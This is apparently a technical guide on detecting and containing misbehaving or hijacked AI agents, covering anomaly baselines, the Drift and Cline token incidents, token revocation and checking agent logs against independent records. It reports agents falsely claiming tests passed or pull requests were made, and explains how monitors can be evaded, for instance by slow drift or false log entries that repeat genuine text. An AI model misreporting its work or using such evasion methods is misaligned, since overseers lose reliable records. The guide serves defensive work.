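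For the test, Shavit joined short recorded tasks into sessions of about 51 calls for 12 simulated users with different habits. With the threshold set so that each method flagged 5% of normal calls, they detected these shares of the bad ones:

| Attack | Plan for the task | Baseline from the current session | Baseline from earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent take extra actions | 76% | 11% | 7% |
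| Another person takes over the session | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| The user's behaviour changes gradually | 5% | 15% | 13% |

A method that flagged calls at random would also detect 5%. The plan doesn't help detect a takeover because the new person's requests produce new plans, which the agent follows correctly. A baseline can show that these requests are unusual for the account, but even the better baseline missed three quarters of the calls. A 5% false-alarm rate would also produce 240 false alarms a day for the support agent. The sessions were artificial and the baselines fairly simple, so richer baselines might do better on real logs.

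### When the model or prompt changes

A baseline describes the agent's past behaviour, so it can become outdated when the model or prompt changes. If the shop installs a new model that checks its work more carefully and makes 15 calls per ticket instead of 12, the daily total rises from 4,800 to 6,000, and an alert set at 5,500 fires every day. If the shop then raises the threshold to 7,000, a thief with the agent's token can make 900 extra calls a day without triggering the alert. A new prompt could also raise the total, for instance by telling the agent to look up the delivery before every refund.

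None of these studies measured how a new model or prompt affects a baseline. The nearest evidence is a test in which Abbasi and colleagues hid more and more tool names from detectors that had learned to recognise them. With every name hidden, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7%, so a baseline that doesn't depend heavily on exact tool names should stay more reliable after updates.

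Before an update, the shop can run the new version on copies of old tickets in a test system and compare the features. It could then give the new version 40 real tickets a day for a week before switching completely. Those 280 tickets would be enough to estimate calls per ticket, but not to learn what is normal for a product recall. The shop should store each baseline with the versions of the model, prompt and tool list it describes. Fixed rules, such as the $100 refund limit, should stay in force throughout because they don't depend on the model.

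If the baseline updates itself every day, an attacker can avoid detection by moving slowly. Suppose an alert fires when the day's refunds are 25% above the average of the previous week. A thief who raises the total by 2% a day will stay about 8% above that average, and the total will double in 35 days. The shop's fixed daily limit of $3,000 would catch this on day 32.

In TraceAegis, new data can add relationships between tools to the baseline but can't remove old ones. If an attack gets into the training data, its sequence of calls will continue to count as acceptable. So will the call patterns of a model the company has since replaced. The shop should rebuild the baseline after an update and leave out any ticket that caused an alarm until someone has checked it.

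### Fixed rules first, then a ranked queue

The shop should use fixed rules to alert someone immediately to rare events that do serious harm, and baselines to decide which of the remaining tickets a person reads first. Each morning, for example, an employee could review the previous day's five most unusual tickets. At five minutes each, this takes 25 minutes, and the workload stays the same after a model update or a bad batch of kettles. Even if this review catches every bad ticket, staff will read 50 tickets for each one they find, but that is far fewer than the 480 false alarms in the earlier example.

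There is some evidence that behaviour helps with ranking. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) studied changes to AWS access policies in 534 controlled runs in a research account. One model scored each change from the policy alone. Another also used information from the surrounding systems and CloudTrail records, such as earlier failed calls, unfamiliar software and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in).

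In each of 207 pairs of runs, the policy and surroundings were the same, but one run was normal and the other suspicious. The model with CloudTrail records ranked the suspicious run higher in 200 pairs, while the policy-only model could not separate them. Adding the surroundings and CloudTrail records reduced the average error in the priority score by 74%. In a simulated review queue, the first 25 places contained 24 high-priority cases, compared with 20 for the policy-only model.

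However, an algorithm set the "correct" priorities using factors such as unfamiliar authentication and the timing of activity, so the model was partly learning to reproduce that algorithm. The study doesn't show that human analysts would agree, and Elsharkawy gives no false-alarm rate for everyday use. The study also didn't test a learned baseline, because the features for first-time actions and departures from an actor's past never varied in the data and were removed. One remaining signal, whether a sign-in used multi-factor authentication, would be useless for the support agent because software normally signs in without it.

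A serious argument against putting rules first is that they cover only what somebody has foreseen. Liu and colleagues developed TraceAegis because they think hand-written rules will always leave gaps. A thief with the support agent's token could refund the orders of accomplices who had opened real tickets, keeping every refund below $100, without breaking any rule. A daily queue might rank those tickets highly, but nobody would read them until the next morning. The shop can reduce this delay by sending an immediate alert for extremely unusual tickets, with the threshold set to produce about one alert a week.

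Rules can also cause many false alarms. A version of Shavit's plan check that limits both tools and arguments flagged at least one call in 33% of harmless tasks. The shop's own rules should do better where they rely on its order records rather than a model's guess about what a task needs, but someone has to maintain them.

The strongest objection is that people may not have to read the alarms. Yan and colleagues pass their alarms to a group of language-model agents, which look for further evidence and reject false alarms for as little as $0.06 per day of logs. If such a review worked reliably for the support agent, 48 false alarms a day would be tolerable and the shop could give baselines a larger role. But model reviewers also make mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, on one benchmark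 it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of normal ones, but on another it flagged 31% of harmless sessions.

It is still better to start with rules. The shop can test a refund limit in an afternoon, but it needs about a month of normal calls to find out whether a baseline's false-alarm rate is low enough. It also has to repeat that test whenever it changes the model.

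## Investigating an alert and cutting off access

When an alert fires, staff have to stop any harm in progress and find out what caused it. They can usually identify the agent and its token within minutes, which is enough to start cutting off access. Finding the cause can take days, and sometimes nobody succeeds.

### From one log entry to everything the token did

Suppose an alert for bulk exports fires on this entry from the invented shop's ticketing system, which logs only one name per action:

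```
16:05:12 export object=tickets rows=6200 caller=support-agent token=7c1e
```

At 400 tickets a day, this export contains about two weeks of customers' messages. An analyst could ask these questions in order:

| Question | Where to look | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | The log entry and the company directory | The support agent |
| For which user? | The authorization server's record of the token | Maria |
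| With which token? | The same record | 7c1e, issued at 16:00 and valid for 60 minutes |
| On which task? | The gateway or harness record with the same request identifier | Ticket T-20561 |
| What else did the token do? | The logs of every system that accepts it | 14 ordinary calls before the export |

The last answer shows how far the damage might extend. When investigating the agent that added a secret to a production blueprint, Graeber treated the sign-in record as the starting point for finding anything else it did with the same token.

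The analyst should search for the agent's account over the preceding days as well as for a single token, because an agent gets a new token when the old one expires and may have a different token for each target system. If the agent created a credential, the analyst has to find out whether anyone has signed in with it.

Graeber also recommends asking the agent's owner what the agent is supposed to do. But one explanation Graeber considers is that an attacker has taken over the owner's account, so a phone call is safer than a message to that account.

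### Five causes of the same log entry

Any of five causes could have produced an entry like the one for the ticket export:

| Cause | What happened in the invented shop | Record that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's instruction | Maria asked for the export for a monthly report | Her request to the agent, and her own sign-in |
| The agent's mistake | The agent wanted one customer's tickets but left out the filter | The model's output, and input that never asked for an export |
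| Text that hijacked the agent | A ticket contained hidden instructions to export everything | The exact text the agent read before the call |
| A stolen token | A thief called the ticketing system directly | An unfamiliar source address, and no matching call in the harness log |
| A person using a shared account | An employee signed in with the agent's password | A company address, no matching call in the harness log, and a record of who was using that computer or password |

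The quickest way to narrow down who made a suspicious call is to look for it in the harness log. If it is there, the agent probably made it, and the analyst can read what came before it. If it isn't, a credential thief or an employee probably made it. A faulty or compromised harness could also have omitted the call, so the analyst should check the gateway's log and the source address too.

Somebody who had taken over Maria's account could have typed the request, so the analyst has to check the address and device used to sign in, and ask Maria whether she made it.

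An agent's mistake can look like an attack. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. A log of the files and variables it read could look the same if an attacker had told it to search for passwords.

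To tell a mistake from a hijacking, the analyst needs the text the agent read, including web pages and tool results. If the harness saved only a summary, or the ticket's author has since edited the ticket, the cause may stay unknown. Neither the model's own explanation nor a second run can establish it. Hidden instructions in the text the agent read don't prove a hijacking if the agent started the export before reading them.

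Activity on a shared account can be hard to trace to one person. If six employees know the password and their office has one internet address, the target system's log won't show which of them logged in. Investigators would need records from the employees' laptops or from the software that stores the password.

If the shop can't determine the cause, it should plan for the worst one it hasn't ruled out. For example, if it can't tell whether somebody stole the token or an employee used the account, it should treat the token as stolen. Replacing a credential unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving a thief with a working one.

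#### An agent hijacked by text

One incident can have two of these causes. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort public problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, somebody reportedly hijacked this agent through text it read, as a step towards obtaining credentials for publishing Cline's software.

On February 17, 2026, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unauthorised person used a publishing token to release a new version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. By 11:23 a.m., Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token.

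Investigators need different evidence for the hijacking and the release. A registry's record of a release can show which token was used to publish it, but not the text that misled an agent earlier. An investigator who examined only the release would find a stolen token but might leave the sorting agent running and vulnerable to the same attack.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies gave it OAuth tokens so it could access their data in Salesforce, a SaaS product for customer records. In August 2025, a thief used these tokens to export that data.

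Salesloft's *Trust Center* explains that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's systems on AWS and took the tokens. Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the exports from August 8 to at least August 18 and concludes that the thief mainly wanted passwords and access keys in the data. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

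#### What one company's logs recorded

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used Salesforce to manage its customer support cases. It published a detailed timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists the types of data |
| August 14 | The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks Salesforce's limits on API use |
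| August 16, 19:28 | The thief counts the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11:56 | The thief starts a bulk export from a new address |
| August 17, 11:15:18 | The export finishes |
| August 17, 11:15:42 | The thief deletes the export job |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |

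The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so an alert about it would probably have come too late. But an alert on the thief's first login, more than four and a half days earlier, would have left enough time to stop the theft.

The thief deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues likewise found that the logs were unaffected when the thief deleted query jobs. They advised companies to review Salesforce's records of Drift's logins and queries, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the thief ran.

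The source address was the best sign that somebody other than Drift was using the tokens. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift connects from and told companies to treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. Many of the thief's addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Some requests also carried the software name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but a more careful thief could have changed it.

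At Cloudflare, the thief used one IP address for the reconnaissance and another for the export, so an analyst who started from the export had to search for the Drift account rather than the address to find the earlier logins.

Checking the IP address a request comes from can also prevent a theft. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity software company. The attempt failed because Okta allowed access only from approved IP addresses. Okta notes that many SaaS vendors don't offer this restriction.

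#### How the access ended

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. CyberScoop reported that, according to Google, this stopped the attacks. The revocation came three days after the export at Cloudflare.

It also didn't cover every connection. Salesloft initially said customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and used them on August 9 to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.

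Salesloft replaced the client keys behind Drift's OAuth connections, which invalidated the affected tokens. It couldn't do the same for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, so those customers had to revoke each key themselves in the other vendor's application.

The intrusion may have continued after the stolen tokens were revoked. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated for Salesloft, dated it from March 22 to September 5, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. The intruder had added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account, and revoking Drift's tokens wouldn't have removed that user. Drift stayed offline until September 16, leaving customers' websites without their chatbot for 11 days.

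A forgotten token can be as dangerous as one in use. The security company Trend Micro notes that the theft also affected SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, which indicates that nobody had deactivated its token when the contract ended. The method worked again from late October 2025, when, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers stole and used Salesforce tokens from another SaaS product, Gainsight.

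### Ways to stop an agent

An agent often has an access token, which it sends to the target system, and a refresh token, which usually lasts much longer. When the access token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one from the authorization server. Revoking the refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access token, but the current one may still work.

Revoking a token may not cut off access immediately, because target systems check tokens in different ways. Some check only the token's signature and expiry time themselves, so they don't detect that the authorization server has revoked it. Others check with the authorization server whether the token is still active (token introspection). If they query the server on every call, revocation takes effect at the next call.

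| Action | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | New sign-ins and tokens | Current access tokens; calls with a user's own token or another key |
| Revoke refresh tokens | Renewal of access tokens | Current access tokens; an agent that can sign in again with its own credential |
| Let access tokens expire | All use of those tokens, but only after expiry | Every call until then; renewal, if the refresh token still works |
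| Block the agent at the gateway | Its next call through the gateway | Calls that bypass the gateway, including a thief's |
| Remove a user's consent | New tokens for that user | Current access tokens; the agent's work for other users and under its own identity |

The way to cut off an agent's access depends on how it gets its tokens. An agent that works without a user normally has no refresh token, because it can get a new access token with its own credential. To stop it, the company has to disable the agent's identity or revoke that credential. If the company disables only one Microsoft agent identity, somebody with the blueprint's secret can still act as the blueprint's other identities.

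These actions may not stop work already under way. A bulk export may continue on the target system's servers after the token that started it has expired. Another tool may have exchanged the agent's token for one of its own, which has a separate expiry time. Staff therefore have to cancel unfinished jobs and look for tokens derived from the agent's token.

If harm is continuing, the shop should block the agent at the gateway and disable its identity immediately. It can then revoke refresh tokens and any consent the agent no longer needs. Stopping the harness also helps if the agent itself is misbehaving, but it has no effect on someone using stolen credentials.

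The company should disable a compromised agent's identity first and delete it after the investigation, because the analyst may still need its permissions and settings. South argues that revoking the agent's credentials isn't enough, and that the company should also delete its identity from every connected system. South suggests sending the deletion through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, although its support for agents is still experimental.

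### How many calls a revoked agent can still make

Suppose the invented support agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 20 calls a minute, six times its average. It starts with a new 60-minute access token, and staff revoke its refresh token after five minutes. The target system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so the number of calls the agent can still make is:

calls = rate × (token lifetime − token age) = 20 × (60 − 5) = 1,100

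The agent had made only 100 calls when staff caught it, so more than 90% of its calls could come after they responded. If it had renewed its token just before they acted, it could make 1,200. Other responses leave much less time:

| Response after five minutes | Further calls |
|---|---|
| Revoke the refresh token; the access token lasts 60 minutes | 1,100 |
| Revoke the refresh token; the access token lasts 15 minutes | 200 |
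| Revoke both tokens; the target system checks with the authorization server once a minute | Up to 20 |
| Revoke access; the target system learns of it and rejects the token within 10 seconds | About 3 |
| Block the agent at the gateway | None through the gateway |

Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Short lifetimes work even when a target system cannot detect that a token has been revoked. However, the agent has to contact the authorization server more often, and an outage there will stop it sooner.

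A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token, but not how much each call can do. The thief at Cloudflare finished the export less than four minutes after logging in, so even a token that expired after five minutes could have allowed it. Limits on export size and source address would have protected better against that theft.

A company can also bind a token to the program that requested it. Okta recommends a method called DPoP, in which the caller has to prove with each request that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief with only the token can't use it. But an intruder who gets into the system that stores the tokens, as happened at Drift, might be able to take the keys too.

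### Sending a revocation to other systems

The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, is a standard way for one system to tell another about a security event. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events for it, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Suppose the invented shop and its payments company both support these standards:

1. The payments company, as the receiver, sets up a stream of events with the shop's authorization server, which is the transmitter. They agree on the types of event and whether the transmitter will send them or the receiver will collect them.
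2. The stream's subjects, the users and agents it covers, include the support agent.
3. Staff revoke the agent's access, and the authorization server writes a signed message about it.
4. The payments company receives the message, checks the signature, sender and intended recipient, and acknowledges it.
5. The payments company finds the agent's sessions and tokens in its own records and rejects further calls with them.

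This is a simplified version of the message, which would really be a signed JSON Web Token:

```
issuer:    login.shop.example
audience:  api.payments.example
subject:   support-agent
event:     session-revoked
time:      2026-12-01 16:05:40 UTC
```

The message reports an event but doesn't cancel any access, so if the payments company only logs it, the agent can keep issuing refunds. To cut off the agent, the company has to match "support-agent" to the tokens it has accepted or issued. If it issued its own token in exchange for the shop's grant, it needs a record linking the two.

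The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would require systems that receive such a message to enforce it without undue delay and to stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. But it makes subscribing to the messages optional, so a payments company could comply and never receive the shop's messages.

Microsoft has its own form of continuous access evaluation (CAE). In Graeber's sign-in record for Agent001, the "Is CAE Token" field is "True", which suggests that Graph could have rejected the token before it expired. The field is "False" for the blueprint's own token. A company that uses Entra can check this field to see which of its agents' tokens might support faster revocation.

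Okta argues that shared signals and a standard way to revoke tokens would help contain incidents like the Drift theft. They could shorten the time between one company deciding to revoke access and another enforcing it. But at Cloudflare, the thief had finished before Salesloft revoked any access, so faster signals would not have helped without earlier detection.

### Repairing the damage

After cutting off access, the company needs a list of the records the agent or thief read, changed or deleted. It can build this list by searching the target systems' logs for every token and account involved. In the invented shop, the log entry for the export shows how many tickets were exported but not which ones. If the ticketing system also logs the query, staff can identify the tickets by running it on a copy of the data from that time.

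The list should include only what the evidence supports. Cloudflare checked its integrations, logins, devices and network logs, and established that the thief had taken the text of support cases but no attachments. It notified the affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the export.

Staff can then restore changed or deleted records from the saved copy, without overwriting legitimate changes made since. They can't undo the disclosure of a message somebody has copied. The shop should keep the damaged records until the investigation is over, because they may contain the text that hijacked the agent.

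#### Replacing secrets

The company also has to replace every password, key or token that the agent could read. Replacing only those the log shows it read is risky, because one query can return thousands of support messages, any of which may contain a password. In the case Udinmwen describes, the assistant collected every variable on the computer, so a review of only the missing configuration file would have missed most of the exposed secrets.

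Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to search their Salesforce data for words such as "password" and "secret", for login page addresses, and for "AKIA", the letters that begin the ID of a long-term AWS key. They also advised customers to check whether anyone had used the secrets they found. Cloudflare wrote its own scanning tools, which looked for known patterns and for text random enough to be a key. The tools found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen data. Cloudflare replaced them all, although it found no suspicious activity involving them.

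The shop can replace its own keys, but it can't change a password for another service that a customer has pasted into a ticket, so it has to tell that customer promptly. Sharing the exact message helps, since the customer may not remember what it contained.

The order of these steps matters because if staff replace a key while the agent can still read the file that contains it, the agent can read the new key too. A new key also gives no protection until staff revoke the old one.

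Graeber's instructions for the Entra incident are to remove the secret that Agent001 added, then disable the agent and remove the role that let it add secrets. Disabling the agent first would be safer, because until then it could add another secret. Its access token might still work for a while afterwards, so staff should check the blueprint's secrets again once the token expires. Anyone who had the new secret could have created more agent identities, so staff also have to find and disable those.

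## Testing the monitoring and checking that its records are complete

After an incident, staff use logs to list what the agent did, so the list can only be as complete as the logs. A missing entry is hard to notice because the log doesn't show where it should have been. Similarly, if an alert rule has never fired, the agent may have behaved well or the rule may not work.

The agent's own account of its work is the least reliable record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained no command that ran a test, only searches through the test files. Another reported having created a pull request, which is a proposal to change shared code, but its log contained only commands that retrieved information.

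### Logs that only the harness writes

A harness's log is better evidence than the model's summary, but like the summary, it comes from a single source. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the harness's record of it.

An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A language model judged each framework and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. Three frameworks kept a log that they only added to, but they wrote it themselves. The other thirteen had no such log. A model from another vendor reached a different verdict on one framework's partial credit but also found none that qualified. The audit excluded Claude Code, which has no public source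 code.

A framework could protect its log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a made-up statement from the model that every test passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody changed the records after aider wrote them.

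Signatures have the same limit. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records of agents' work, but acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is true or includes every relevant fact. Both protections are still useful against someone who edits the log afterwards.

Harnesses also lose entries when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent rejected replies for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument, yet the resulting records looked complete.

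### Why a careful reader is not enough

A company might hope that a good analyst, or a language model, would notice a false record. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing one place in each of 115 records. They removed an entry, added one or changed one, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. Readers saw the altered and original copies separately and had to say whether each was altered:

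| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from original ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini found more alterations only because it flagged records more readily, including two in five of the originals.

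In 74–91% of runs, the models correctly named the software fault the agent was working on. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. Newer models may detect more alterations, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

### Comparing the record with a second one

Dai and colleagues therefore had separate software keep a second record, which they call a ledger, of every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two records. An entry only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and an entry only in the harness's record was an addition or a change.

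In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before doing 84 runs across three harnesses with GPT-5.5. They then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for additions and changes flagged none of the 84 original records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had failed to record some calls.

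False alarms were a bigger problem in an earlier test on 115 other pairs of records. The comparison reported 109 of the alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms came from harmless differences, such as a final tool result that the harness never sent back to the model. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading these records, so the later test is better evidence. A company that starts comparing its own logs should expect many harmless differences at first.

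Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries to the record that the check would miss. The check caught all 65 entries with newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it tested only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

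A harness can give false information to both the model and the log. In one experiment, the researchers changed failed test results to passes before the results reached the model or the ledger's copy of the messages. But the ledger's process log contained each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The study covered five coding agents and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, so a company shouldn't expect to catch 97% of false entries in its own logs. The researchers also kept the ledger in their own sandbox. A payments company's log is more independent, but it doesn't include what the model read.

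### Matching two logs in both directions

The invented shop can apply the same method to its refunds. Each night, after the payments company's late records have arrived, a program could take these steps:

1. Collect the day's refunds under the support agent's identity from the harness log and the payments log.
2. Reduce each entry to its request number, order number and amount.
3. Report any request number that appears twice in either log.
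4. Match the remaining entries by request number.
5. Report entries without a match and matched entries whose details differ.

The third step matters because one genuine harness entry could otherwise account for two refunds, much like the repeated sentences that escaped the check in *Hearsay*. This query does the matching:

```sql
SELECT h.request_id AS harness_request,
       p.request_id AS payments_request,
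       h.order_id AS harness_order,
       p.order_id AS payments_order,
       h.amount AS harness_amount,
       p.amount AS payments_amount
FROM harness_refunds h
FULL JOIN payments_refunds p ON p.request_id = h.request_id
WHERE h.request_id IS NULL
   OR p.request_id IS NULL
   OR h.order_id IS DISTINCT FROM p.order_id
   OR h.amount IS DISTINCT FROM p.amount;
```

`FULL JOIN` keeps the unmatched entries from both logs, which are the main thing the shop is looking for.

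A mismatch can have several causes:

| Mismatch | Possible causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the payments log | A thief used the token; the harness dropped the entry; another program shares the identity | The source address and the gateway's log |
| Only in the harness log | The call failed or never arrived; the harness invented it; the payments record is late or lost | The reply the harness received, and the order's current state |
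| In both, with different details | Somebody altered an entry; the harness logged the model's request but sent something else; one log uses cents and the other dollars | The gateway's copy of the call |

A mismatch between records rarely makes its cause obvious. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the open-source agent OpenClaw, treats a tool call that appears in the log files but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. In SWE-agent, a call can be missing just because of a flaw in the harness.

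A wrong detail in an agent's report can matter as much as a missing entry. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported searching a cloud region in Montreal when its call had named Ashburn. The paper also proposes separate rates for hidden calls, which the agent made but didn't report, and fabricated calls, which it reported but didn't make. This is better than a single mismatch rate because a hidden refund could be a theft in progress, while a fabricated one has moved no money.

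Checking only that the expected tools appear in the log detects missing calls much less reliably than comparing the log with a second record. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted all the tool calls from the records of 48 runs by financial agents. An exact comparison with a second record flagged all 48 runs. A search for the names of required tools flagged only 24, because the deleted calls in the other runs were optional. Both records originally came from the same process, so neither check would have detected a call that the process failed to record.

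The shop's agent issues about 40 refunds a day, so an employee can check every mismatch. Database reads are harder to match because one tool call may run several queries. The program can group these queries by the ticket number in their labels and report any group with no corresponding tool call. To find a refund missing from both logs, the shop would need a third record, such as its bank statement.

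### What a claim about an agent must fix in advance

Matching two logs shows whether they agree, but a customer or auditor usually wants to know whether a statement about the agent is true. For example, the firm in Zhao's constructed case about emailed attachments says that a person approves every external email its agent sends.

Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it fixes four things, which the firm could write down like this:

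| Required element | The firm's version |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an email with an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | All such emails from March 1 to 31, 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
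| Decision rule | The conditions for each of the three verdicts |

The precise claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. Both differences would probably surprise a customer who had read only the original statement.

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. It is "supported" if evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

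#### The firm's emails in March

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. The verdict is undecidable because the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent.

The auditor then gets the logs for the three emails described earlier. One has a matching grant, so it complied, but a single compliant email can't establish the claim about the whole month. Another, sent to a press address, has only a chat confirmation. This email disproves the claim, provided that the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have approved it. A grant for the third email may have been in the lost log, so the auditor can't determine whether that email complied.

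The auditor also finds that the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, but lists only three of the four emails that the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the missing email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which, so the verdict on this email is undecidable too. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the firm could settle similar cases in future.

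#### Why a confirmation is not a grant

When a person clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the agent's own software records the click. The entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under somebody's account. Faulty or compromised software could write the same entry without any click, and the entry may not include the recipient and attachment the person saw.

A grant comes from the authorization server, which the agent doesn't control. Under P-7, the grant names the recipient and the attachment, and the person signs in to approve it. The mail gateway can compare those details with the email before delivering it. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues also distinguishes grants from local confirmations, which "do not by themselves constitute authorization."

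Neither record shows that the person understood the email. Asking for a separate approval each time wouldn't solve this, and Zhao warns that it may encourage people to approve automatically. One grant for a defined batch is easier to consider properly, and an auditor can still check it.

#### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim

The firm's claim covers every email in March, so a single violation makes it false. To support the claim, the firm has to rule out any violation, including one missing from its log.

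Zhao proves that an agent's log alone can't show whether the agent had a valid grant for everything it did. Suppose the log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both, and the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would be valid in both cases.

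A gateway that every email must pass through would record *c*. That record and a complete log of grants would together show that the claim is false. Records from the gateway and the server that listed only *a* and *b* and their grants could support the claim, but only if the agent could not bypass the gateway.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their log but never invent them.
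- Independent systems accurately record everything that passes through them, and the agent's team can't alter or forge those records.
- An approval recorded under a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

The first assumption is the easiest to doubt, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent entries with little difficulty. If the firm's harness could also invent entries, its entry for the email to the press address might be false, and a person using the shared account might have sent the email. The finding against the firm would then be less certain. The third assumption fails if somebody steals an employee's password. These doubts don't affect the proofs that independent records are necessary for support, because a less trustworthy agent only makes its log weaker evidence.

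#### A claim for the invented shop

The invented shop might tell customers that its agent opens their records only when they write in. The shop could check this claim if it covered every read by the agent's database account in November 2026 and included the exception for people who buy presents. A single read of customer 2209's record for the kettle ticket would then disprove the claim.

To support the claim, the shop would have to show that pgAudit ran all month and logged the customer number for every read. It would also have to show that the agent couldn't get the same data from another source, such as old tickets. An outside auditor might object that the team running the agent also manages the database and so could alter both logs. The shop could answer most of that objection by copying each database log entry, as soon as it is written, to storage that another team controls.

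### Testing with planted violations

Complete logs are useful only if the alerts work, and the most direct way to find out is to break the rules on purpose. The invented shop could plant these violations, using test customers and orders that it has paid for itself:

| Kind | Planted action | What should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside the task | On one test customer's ticket, the agent opens another test customer's record | The customer-record rule |
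| Harmful change | The agent issues eleven $60 refunds on test orders within an hour | The $600 hourly limit |
| Gain in privilege | A tester adds a secret to a test blueprint without an approved change | The directory rule |
| Stolen token | A tester uses the agent's token on another computer to refund $1 | The nightly match between the two logs |

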